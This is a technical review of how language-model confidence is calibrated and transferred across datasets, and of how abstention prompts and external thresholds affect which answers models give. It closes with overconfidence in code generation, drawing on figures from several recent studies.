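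Two of those five cases, the TruthfulQA maps tested on MMLU, are doubtful. The uncorrected ECE on MMLU should be the same for every map, but the paper's reductions, given in both points and percentages, imply 20.6 points for the MMLU maps and 33.1 for the TruthfulQA maps. After correction, the TruthfulQA maps left an ECE of 13.2 points with token probability and 12.5 with agreement, compared with 11.0 and 10.4 for the maps fitted on MMLU.

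The other three cases are all transfers between SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. In the clearest one, the token-probability map from SQuAD 2.0 reduced ECE on TruthfulQA by 61.4%, compared with 42.3% for TruthfulQA's own map. TruthfulQA's gap was 22.9 points, too large to call a weak signal, so these cases don't confirm that explanation. The smallest gap in the study was for wording on MMLU, where MMLU's own map reduced ECE the most.

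Yeh and colleagues also used a measure of their own, Faithfulness Divergence, which is high when an outcome would surprise a reader. On MMLU, all six maps from other datasets reduced it more than MMLU's own maps did. However, a map that lowers confidence too far can score better on this measure than an accurate one. When readers largely agree on how confident an answer sounds, the measure is roughly half the odds against the actual outcome, as implied by the answer's wording. At 80% confidence, that is 2 for a wrong answer and 0.125 for a right one. For answers that are right 72% of the time, the average is lowest, and therefore best, at a confidence of about 62%.

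The role of direction is clearer from the arithmetic. Fitting a Platt map makes its average output on the source equal to the source's accuracy. Write $a_s$ and $a_t$ for the accuracy on the source and target, and $m_s$ and $m_t$ for the average corrected confidence on each. Since $m_s = a_s$, the target's gap after correction is

$$G_{\text{after}} = m_t - a_t = (a_s - a_t) + (m_t - m_s)$$

The correction works on average if the corrected confidence changes between datasets by as much as accuracy does. Afrin and Shihab use the same relation to show that the calibration error is at least the change in accuracy minus the change in average corrected confidence.

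Suppose a map subtracts the source's average gap, $G_s$, from every confidence. The target's average gap then changes from $G_t$ to $G_t - G_s$, which is smaller in size only if the source's gap has the same sign as the target's and is less than twice as large. This calculation fits Yeh and colleagues' results for wording when MMLU is the source. Subtracting MMLU's gap of 4.9 points would remove 14% of TruthfulQA's gap and 17% of SQuAD 2.0's, and the actual reductions in ECE were 12% and 21%.

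At the other extreme, confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. The fitted slope is then close to zero, the map gives every answer the source's accuracy, and the remaining gap is $a_s - a_t$. The same carry-over appeared when models learned their confidence in training. The wording on SQuAD 2.0 came close to this case, with an AUROC of 0.497. A map that gave every answer SQuAD 2.0's accuracy of 56% would leave the models about 16 points underconfident on MMLU, although they were overconfident on both datasets before calibration. Yeh and colleagues don't report signed gaps after transfer, so a switch from overconfidence to underconfidence could be hidden in their ECE figures.

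Calibration maps can therefore transfer well from one dataset to another but poorly in the reverse direction. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of maths problems of varying difficulty and found that the maps often transferred asymmetrically across datasets and models. This could be partly because a correction large enough for a hard set can be too large for an easy one.

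A calibrator can also fail when the signed gap is the same on both datasets. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half of the answers have a confidence of 25% and half 75%. On the source, these confidences match the accuracy exactly. On the target, the answers at 25% are right 75% of the time and the answers at 75% are right 25% of the time. The signed gap is zero on both datasets, but the calibration error on the target is 50 points.

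### When the directions differ

In an invented example, a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and the other half 0.70 on both datasets. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the source dataset and underconfident by 10 on the target dataset.

| Raw confidence | Accuracy on source | Corrected confidence | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.70 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 | 85% |
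| Average: 0.80 | 60% | 0.60 | 90% |

A Platt map with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −0.53 corrects the source dataset perfectly. On the target dataset, it increases underconfidence from 10 points to 30 and raises the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.18. AUROC stays the same, so a check of discrimination would not reveal the damage. Before the correction, a program with an external threshold of 0.75 released answers with a confidence of 0.90, which are right 95% of the time, but after the correction it releases no answers.

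Transfer in the other direction is just as harmful. A map fitted on the target raises confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 and from 0.70 to 0.85, so applying it to the source increases overconfidence from 20 points to 30.

Afrin and Shihab tested how often transferred maps do harm when language models act as judges, giving the probability that another model's answer is correct. They used eight small judges and eight kinds of task, which gave 448 combinations of judge, source and target. Platt maps fitted on the source worsened the Brier score on the target in 34% of combinations, compared with 13% for temperature scaling.

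Platt scaling's intercept probably accounts for much of the difference. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't simply output the source dataset's success rate for every answer. In 20% of the Platt fits, the slope was below 0.01, so nearly every answer got the same probability. Each fit used only 24 labelled examples, and some source datasets had very high or very low accuracy.

Stronger judges had better probabilities to start with, so transferred Platt maps could worsen them more. The maps made probabilities worse in 55% of transfers for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052.

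Transferring calibrators also made decisions worse. When Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt map on seven tasks and used it on the eighth, the share of answers above a threshold of 0.5 fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. They don't break the transfers down by the direction of the gaps, so the 34% includes maps that overshot or were noisy as well as maps that moved confidence the wrong way.

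### Corrections that adapt to the new questions

If it is unknown whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on the new questions, or if this differs among them, a correction needs some information about those questions. Murphy's offsets for forecasts use labelled outcomes for each source. Several other methods are designed to work with fewer labels or none.

Few-shot recalibration, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses 20 questions from the new domain without their answers. A separate language model with 7 billion parameters reads these questions and predicts how accurate the main model will be above each of ten confidence thresholds. Subtraction then gives the accuracy between two thresholds. If 100 answers have a confidence above 0.8 and 85% of them are right, and 40 have a confidence above 0.9 and 95% of them are right, then 85 − 38 = 47 of the 60 answers in between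 are right, or 78%. Their corrected confidence is 0.78. Because the prediction depends on the domain, the method can lower confidence in law and raise it in biology.

The recalibrator requires labelled data for training, but no labels from the new domain. Li and colleagues built 20,000 mixtures of labelled subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and trained the recalibrator on the true accuracies for each mixture. The table gives the average ECE on new mixtures of MMLU subjects, in percentage points.

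| Correction | LLaMA-65B | PaLM2-Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| Temperature fitted on all subjects | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Temperature fitted on 20 labelled examples from the mixture | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Few-shot recalibration | 7.4 | 5.3 |

The improvement is an average, and uncorrected confidence still had the lower ECE on 38% of the mixtures for PaLM2-Large and 16% for LLaMA-65B. These new mixtures were made up of subjects already in the training data. Li and colleagues tested unseen domains on XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They used the recalibrator to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers should be right. The threshold met this target on 74% of the mixtures, compared with 63% when they used a single curve averaged over all the training data.

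Few-shot recalibration is also biased toward underestimating accuracy, because Li and colleagues penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates. With equal penalties, the success rate at the 90% target on MMLU fell from 85% to 68%. The unequal penalty helps someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers, but in domains where the model is underconfident, it could leave some of that underconfidence uncorrected.

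*BUDDY* combines a large source dataset with a small one from the target. It fits an ensemble of calibrators on the source and adjusts the temperature separately for different groups of questions, which can correct overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another. It then adapts the result to the target by giving more weight to examples that resemble it. *BUDDY* reports consistent improvements over other methods on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

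The method assumes that source and target are the same task and that their questions overlap. Afrin and Shihab weighted source examples by their resemblance to the target before fitting a Platt map. The weights reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in an artificial test with overlapping data, but left it at 0.362 in transfer between real tasks. In the real tasks, a classifier could tell source questions from target questions almost perfectly, so hardly any source example resembled the target more than another, and the weights came out nearly equal.

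Binary agreement needs no correctness labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) have a model answer each calibration question twice and record a 1 if the two answers agree and a 0 if they don't. One such result is weak evidence about a single question, so the method pools results across questions. For example, if 100 answers have a confidence near 0.9 and 70 of them match the second answer, the average rate of agreement at that confidence is about 70%. Isotonic regression uses all the questions to learn how agreement varies with confidence. After that, the model answers each new question only once, and the calibrator converts its confidence into the expected rate of agreement.

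The simple version calibrates the model's token probability. A second version trains a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's internal activity, then calibrates the predictor's output. When calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, the simple version reduced average ECE from 19.7 points to 6.9 across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Calibrating with correctness labels reduced it to 5.1.

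Zollo and colleagues then calibrated on some questions and tested on others. They moved between language groups within one set of maths problems in eight tests, between that set and GSM8K in two, and between three sets of factual and science questions in six. ECE is in percentage points.

| Confidence | Across languages | Between maths sets | Between question-answering sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
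| Simple version | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Version with trained predictor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

The simple version did worse than no correction when fitted on one maths dataset and used on another. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another. The trained predictor transferred better, but it beat raw token probability on maths by only 0.6 points. Sampling 100 answers to each new question avoids the transfer problem because it measures agreement directly, but it takes far more computation.

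An operator who has the new questions can avoid most of this problem by collecting two answers to each of a few hundred of them and refitting the calibrator. Refitting can't correct the overconfidence that arises when a model repeats the same wrong answer. If answers with 80% agreement are right only 60% of the time, a calibrator that predicts agreement perfectly is still 20 points overconfident. Checking whether two answers match therefore can't establish whether confidence is too high or too low. The token probabilities in these tests were also consistently overconfident, so the results provide little evidence about targets where they are underconfident.

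### How many labels show the direction

Establishing the sign of the gap takes some labelled answers from the target, but often not many. For each answer, subtract the outcome (1 or 0) from the confidence. The average of these differences is the signed gap $G$, and the average of their squares is the Brier score. With $n$ labelled answers drawn at random, the standard error of the gap is therefore about

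$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Brier} - G^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 100 labelled answers have an average confidence of 80%, an accuracy of 70% and a Brier score of 0.22. The gap is +10 points, with a standard error of 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about +1 to +19. This is just enough to conclude that the model is overconfident.

Another sample of 100 might give a smaller gap and an interval that includes zero. To have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires

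$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{\mathrm{Brier} - G^2}{G^2}$$

The table applies this to a model that gives every answer the same confidence and is right 70% of the time. For this model, $\mathrm{Brier} - G^2$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| True gap, either direction | Labels for a 50% chance | Labels for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 323 | 660 |
| 10 points | 81 | 165 |
| 20 points | 21 | 42 |
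| 30 points | 9 | 19 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. If the wording's confidence had been constant in Yeh and colleagues' experiment, SQuAD 2.0, with a gap of 28.5 points, would have needed about 24 labels, and MMLU, with a gap of 4.9 points, about 660. The normal approximation behind the table is rough for samples as small as 9 or 19.

The same calculation helps explain why two studies of small labelled sets disagree. Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature on 16 labelled examples from the target, and it did harm in only 9% of transfers. Li and colleagues fitted one on 20 labelled examples and made average calibration worse. With 20 labels and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin on the gap is 20 points either way. The judges in Afrin and Shihab's study had an average raw ECE of 39 points, so even a crude correction helped. In Li and colleagues' study, PaLM2-Large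 had a raw ECE of only 6.3 points, which is far too small to measure with 20 labels.

A formal guarantee requires more labelled examples. Afrin and Shihab calculate that estimating accuracy and average confidence to within 5 points takes 1,266 labelled target examples, for six candidate calibrators at once and without the normal approximation. The smaller numbers in the table are enough for finding the likely sign of one gap. Anyone considering a calibrator from another dataset can first test it on the same labelled examples, by checking whether the gap changes sign after correction.

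Each kind of question needs its own labels, because overconfidence on one kind and underconfidence on another cancel out when the results are pooled. In the law and biology example, about 84 labelled law questions and 32 labelled biology questions would give an 80% chance, for each subject, of detecting whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

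## Prompts that tell the model when to abstain

Unlike a calibrator, an instruction in the prompt requires no labelled answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the scoring rule with a threshold $t$ in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest stating the rule in the prompt. Their 2026 wording tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$. As in the version with penalties, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $t$.

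Telling a model when to abstain doesn't correct its confidence, so an overconfident model that follows the instruction exactly still answers too often, and an underconfident one still abstains too often.

Kalai and colleagues tried the prompt on four frontier models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that always abstains. Abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 3 points at the 0.75 threshold and 9 points at 0.9. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −0.20 and −1.01 per question at these thresholds, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged −0.05 and −1.50. A negative average means that the share of a model's answers that were right was below the threshold, so these models answered too often.

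### One line has more effect than the threshold

Such a prompt offers abstention as a reply and sets a threshold, and either could raise abstention. Dongsun Moon separated the two effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), using checkpoints from three successive stages of each model's training. The 1,000 short questions came equally from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure subjects. On 500 of them, Moon tried each threshold with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention across the 12 checkpoints.

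| Prompt | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never lower abstention.

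Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

Constant abstention doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold, since a model that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question should abstain at all three thresholds. With the line, the models' decisions mostly fit such a belief, but without it many did not. A model that declines a question at 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, but models broke this pattern somewhere across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions. The final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%.

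### Giving the model its probability of being right

A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. Moon therefore supplied the number. For 50 questions, the prompt contained the model's own answer, a probability $c$ that this answer was correct, and the rule with threshold $t$. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If $g(c,t)$ is its average probability of giving the answer, the effect of the threshold at a supplied probability $c$ is

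$$d(c) = g(c, 0.5) - g(c, 0.9)$$

When $c$ is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, the rule requires the model to answer at the lower threshold and abstain at the higher one, so $d$ should be 1. When $c$ is 20%, 40% or 95%, the required choice is the same at both thresholds, so $d$ should be 0. Moon's score is the average $d$ in the first set minus the average in the second. A model that always follows the rule scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

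This measure penalizes a model that responds gradually rather than switching sharply at the threshold. Moon therefore also estimated the supplied probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final OLMo 3, this point was 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It rose with the threshold, but only about a third as far as it should have. For the final Tulu 3, it moved in the wrong direction, from 11% to 5%.

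Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the supplied number, so their results could still partly reflect poor estimates. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied number, which suggests it failed to compare that number with the threshold.

Two larger models did better on this test. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. But when they answered real questions with the abstention line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4. Their better use of supplied probabilities did not carry over to decisions that required them to judge their own answers.

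Training helped only partly. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the training data. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75). But when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, this version answered 93% of questions at 0.75.

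### Moving the threshold outside the model

An external threshold doesn't require the model to obey an instruction. Moon had each model answer every question, measured P(True) for the answer, and used isotonic regression to turn it into a corrected probability. A program then released the answer only if this probability exceeded $t$. To keep a question's label from affecting its own corrected probability, Moon fitted the correction on four fifths of the 500 questions, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth.

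The table compares this with the abstention line. The score is how many more points per question the model earns than it would by always abstaining, which equals coverage × (accuracy − threshold).

| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Abstention line | 7% | 82% | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | Abstention line | 9% | 84% | +0.008 |
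| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | Abstention line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

At 0.5, the external threshold clearly did better than the abstention line, which made the models act as if they were severely underconfident. They declined many questions that they had a better than even chance of getting right. At 0.75, the difference was too small to show which method was better.

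The external threshold probably did better at 0.5 because it answered more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) was not clearly better than the models' own decisions at picking out the correct ones. Neither method came close to perfect selection, which would have scored 0.237 at this threshold.

These results required labels from the same mix of questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored −0.066, while the abstention line scored +0.005. Dividing −0.066 by 0.29 puts accuracy 23 points below the threshold, so only about 52% of the released answers were right, although each had a corrected probability above 75%.

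In the opposite direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious, and the program answered too rarely instead of too often. At 0.75, it released 11% of answers, about 89% of which were right, and scored about the same as the abstention line. At 0.5, it scored 0.104 higher than the line.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests a stronger external filter. Juan Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge 8,000 answers that Qwen3-14B gave to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They corrected the selector's output with Platt scaling, using 500 more TriviaQA questions. They then applied the selector without refitting to Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table compares the selector with a filter that uses Qwen3-14B's own P(True), corrected the same way. The scores use the same scale as the previous table.

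| Questions | Threshold | Filter | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | P(True) | 40% | 77% | +0.048 |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | Selector | 41% | 84% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | Selector | 21% | 89% | +0.008 |
| Natural Questions | 0.65 | P(True) | 21% | 37% | −0.060 |
| Natural Questions | 0.65 | Selector | 15% | 54% | −0.016 |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 | Selector | 4% | 66% | −0.008 |

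At 0.85, the P(True) filter released only two answers on TriviaQA and one on Natural Questions.

On Natural Questions, the selector was overconfident by at least 11 points on the answers it released at 0.65 and by at least 19 points at 0.85. The problem was mainly calibration, since the selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for P(True).

Strict grading accounts for part of the loss. The automatic grader required an exact match with a listed answer, and when Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses by hand, they found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. After they corrected the labels they had reviewed, the selector's average score on Natural Questions rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score for always abstaining.

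Even so, both filters did much better than stating the threshold in the prompt. With the threshold prompt alone, the original Qwen3-14B answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. On Natural Questions, it answered 57% and got 74% of those answers wrong.

### Some larger models do use their confidence

Most of Moon's evidence comes from small models, so it does not show that all language models fail to follow a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and three open models with 27 to 671 billion parameters. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models first answered without being able to abstain, and the researchers calibrated the token probabilities of these answers with temperature scaling. They then asked the same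 questions with abstention as a fifth option.

GPT-4o's calibrated confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Adding stated confidence improved the predictions for each model, although it was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

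Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activity between questions the model was confident about and questions it was not, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when its activity was shifted most strongly toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when it was shifted most strongly toward high confidence.

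The researchers also gave the models thresholds from 0% to 100%. Unlike Moon's small models, GPT-4o responded strongly to them, but it was much too cautious. The fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

$$t_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

where $c$ is its calibrated confidence in percent. At 80% confidence, it was already undecided at a threshold of 46%. Solving the formula for $c$ shows that a stated threshold of 50% had the effect of a threshold of about 82%. At a stated threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, even though a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

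The two studies differ in more than model size. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and in their threshold prompt they told the model to silently estimate its probability of being correct before deciding whether to answer. Wording also mattered for large models. The original threshold prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, so they tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it always abstain at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when abstention was optional.

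### Do abstention prompts suit overconfident models?

Encouraging abstention in the prompt seems a natural way to correct an overconfident model, which gives wrong answers that it should withhold. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested where this works by giving GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no questions from 11 domains under three prompts. One required an answer, another allowed abstention if the question was too unclear to answer responsibly, and the third also allowed abstention but asked the model to criticise its reasoning first.

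Okutomi used the Brier score and gave every abstention the error of a 50% forecast, 0.25. Suppose a model has confidence $c$, above 50%, in answers that are right with frequency $r$. Replacing them with abstentions improves the score when their own Brier score is above 0.25:

$$c^2 + r(1-2c) > 0.25, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < \frac{c + 0.5}{2}$$

When a model is 90% confident, abstaining therefore helps only if its answers are right less than 70% of the time. If the model is calibrated or underconfident, abstaining always makes the score worse.

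The results by domain mostly fit this calculation. The self-critical prompt reduced the average error by 0.101 on medical epidemiology, 0.099 on social statistics and 0.064 on geography and travel. It increased the error by 0.039 on entertainment, 0.049 on literature and media, and 0.064 on technical standards. Domains with more confident wrong answers under the first prompt tended to benefit more (rank correlation 0.71).

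The plain error rate predicted the benefit at least as well, with a correlation of 0.85, so the result doesn't show that overconfidence matters more than difficulty. Both measures require labelled answers. A measure based only on the model's reported confidence had a correlation of −0.07, so someone without labels could not have used it to choose which domains to apply the prompt in.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the contents of the prompt in *I-CALM*. In the full version, they ask the model for a confidence number, state the reward for each outcome, and list five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the model must also give its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right or a wrong answer.

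If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The table gives this threshold for four sets of rewards that Zong and colleagues tried on GPT-5 mini with PopQA, without the five principles. (The paper's appendix lists the model's identifier as GPT-5.5.)

| Right, wrong, abstain | Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong among answers given |
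|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 42% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 45% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 43% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 68% | 29% |

The model's behaviour hardly changed when the threshold rose from 70% to 99.4%. Only the huge reward for abstaining changed it much, and even then the model kept answering questions, although abstaining would always have earned more. As in Moon's experiment, making abstention attractive had more effect than changing the threshold implied by the rule.

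The other parts of the prompt also affected how often GPT-5 mini answered. With all three parts and the first set of rewards, it answered 56% of questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence number, it answered only 25%, so asking for a number made the model less likely to refuse.

An external threshold on stated confidence worked about as well as the full prompt for two of the three models. Zong and colleagues set the threshold to release as many answers as the prompt did. With the threshold, 32% of GPT-5 mini's released answers were wrong, compared with 36% with the prompt. The figures were 33% and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 57% and 52% for Llama 3 8B.

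An abstention prompt can make even an overconfident model far too cautious, as Llama 3 8B also shows. When Zong and colleagues asked only for its confidence, it had an ECE of 53 points and a Brier score of 0.50, which fit a model that is about 84% confident and 30% accurate. When they told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, it answered just 0.2% of the questions and withheld more than 99% of its right answers.

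### Right answers that users never see

Accuracy among the answers given can hide how many right answers a prompt causes the model to withhold. The table shows how many right and wrong answers the user would get per 100 questions when the model has to answer and when it may abstain. The figures come from the published accuracy and abstention rates. The last column gives the share of withheld answers that were right.

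| Model and prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, cautious | 64 → 32 | 36 → 11 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, self-critical | 64 → 39 | 36 → 19 | 59% |
| GPT-4o, optional abstention | 64 → 30 | 36 → 13 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 48 → 23 | 52 → 6 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini, full I-CALM prompt | 45 → 36 | 55 → 20 | 20% |

For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, the last column assumes that the prompt didn't change the answers themselves. For GPT-5 mini, it uses the guesses the model gave after abstaining.

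The first three prompts withheld more right answers than wrong ones. Because 64% of all answers were right, withholding at random would have given 64% in the last column, so these prompts did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o's prompt was unusually discouraging. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised the model to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o's calibrated token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so an external threshold releasing the same number of answers would probably have kept many more of the right ones.

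The threshold determines whether the errors avoided are worth the correct answers lost. Moon's abstention line led the final OLMo 3 to decline 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. When it had to answer those 483 questions, it got 32% right, or about 155. Answering them all would have scored worse than declining them all, because 32% is below the threshold. Giving only the answers with a better than even chance of being right would have scored higher than either.

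An underconfident model already declines questions that it would probably get right, and a prompt that encourages abstention makes it decline more of them.

Abstention also does not necessarily correct a model's confidence in its remaining answers. When the final OLMo 3 had to answer every question, it stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers. With the rule at a threshold of 0.75 and no abstention line, it declined 70% of the questions, but only about 56% of the answers it gave were right. On 65% of the questions, it abstained even though its stated confidence was above the threshold. A user would therefore lose many answers and still have no reason to trust the stated confidence in the rest.

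The full I-CALM prompt somewhat improved the calibration of stated confidence. Compared with a prompt that only asked for confidence, it reduced ECE over all questions from 17 to 10 points for GPT-5 mini, from 39 to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 53 to 45 for Llama 3 8B. Most of the error remained for Gemini and Llama.

Prompts that introduce doubt can also create underconfidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and measured how confident Gemma remained in its first choice. They let Gemma see that choice in only some of the trials.

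The researchers compared the model's final confidence with the result of Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The correct confidence in the first choice is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The table gives the average difference from the correct confidence, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

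| Advice | First choice hidden | First choice shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When the model couldn't see its first choice, it lost about 2.6 times as much confidence as it should have after receiving advice that disagreed with that choice. Even advice with 50% accuracy, which carries no information on a question with two options, usually made it switch if its initial confidence was below 77%. When the model could see its first choice, its confidence rose without any new evidence, and this increase more than offset the overreaction to disagreement.

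The study didn't allow the model to abstain, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the model would withhold because of this doubt. But if disagreement lowers the model's confidence in a right answer from 80% to 50%, a model told to abstain below 75% will withhold an answer it would otherwise have given. Adding a round of criticism before the abstention decision can therefore turn overconfidence into underconfidence, so the signed gap needs to be checked again afterwards.

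## Code generation, where confidence barely separates right from wrong

An external threshold or an abstention prompt can pick out right answers only if the model is more confident in them than in its wrong ones. When language models write programs, this difference in confidence is often tiny. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured it for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote Python programs for HumanEval+ (164 short functions), MBPP+ (378 introductory problems), and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that rely heavily on software libraries). A program counted as right if it passed the task's tests.

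In the table, confidence is the average probability of the tokens in a program. The signed gaps, in percentage points, are calculated from the paper's separate averages for passing and failing programs.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | Confidence, passing | Confidence, failing | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 34.1% | 96.2% | 95.6% | +62 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 95.1% | 94.3% | +25 |
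| HumanEval+ | OpenCoder | 78.0% | 95.6% | 94.8% | +17 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 94.7% | 93.5% | +23 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0% | 92.5% | 91.9% | +46 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 94.4% | 93.8% | +28 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2% | 92.4% | 92.2% | +21 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 90.1% | 88.1% | +24 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5% | 94.3% | 95.6% | +89 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 91.3% | 90.9% | +70 |
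| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 23.8% | 93.6% | 93.4% | +70 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | 89.7% | 92.0% | +84 |

The models passed 34% to 78% of tasks on HumanEval+ but only 6.5% to 24% on BigCodeBench, while their confidence stayed around 90% or higher. On the first two benchmarks, they were at most 2 points more confident in passing programs than in failing ones. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder were more confident in the programs that failed. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't explain this reversal. Qwen2.5-Coder kept up with DeepSeek-Coder on the first two benchmarks but passed fewer than half as many tasks on BigCodeBench, so a formatting problem might have caused many of its failures.

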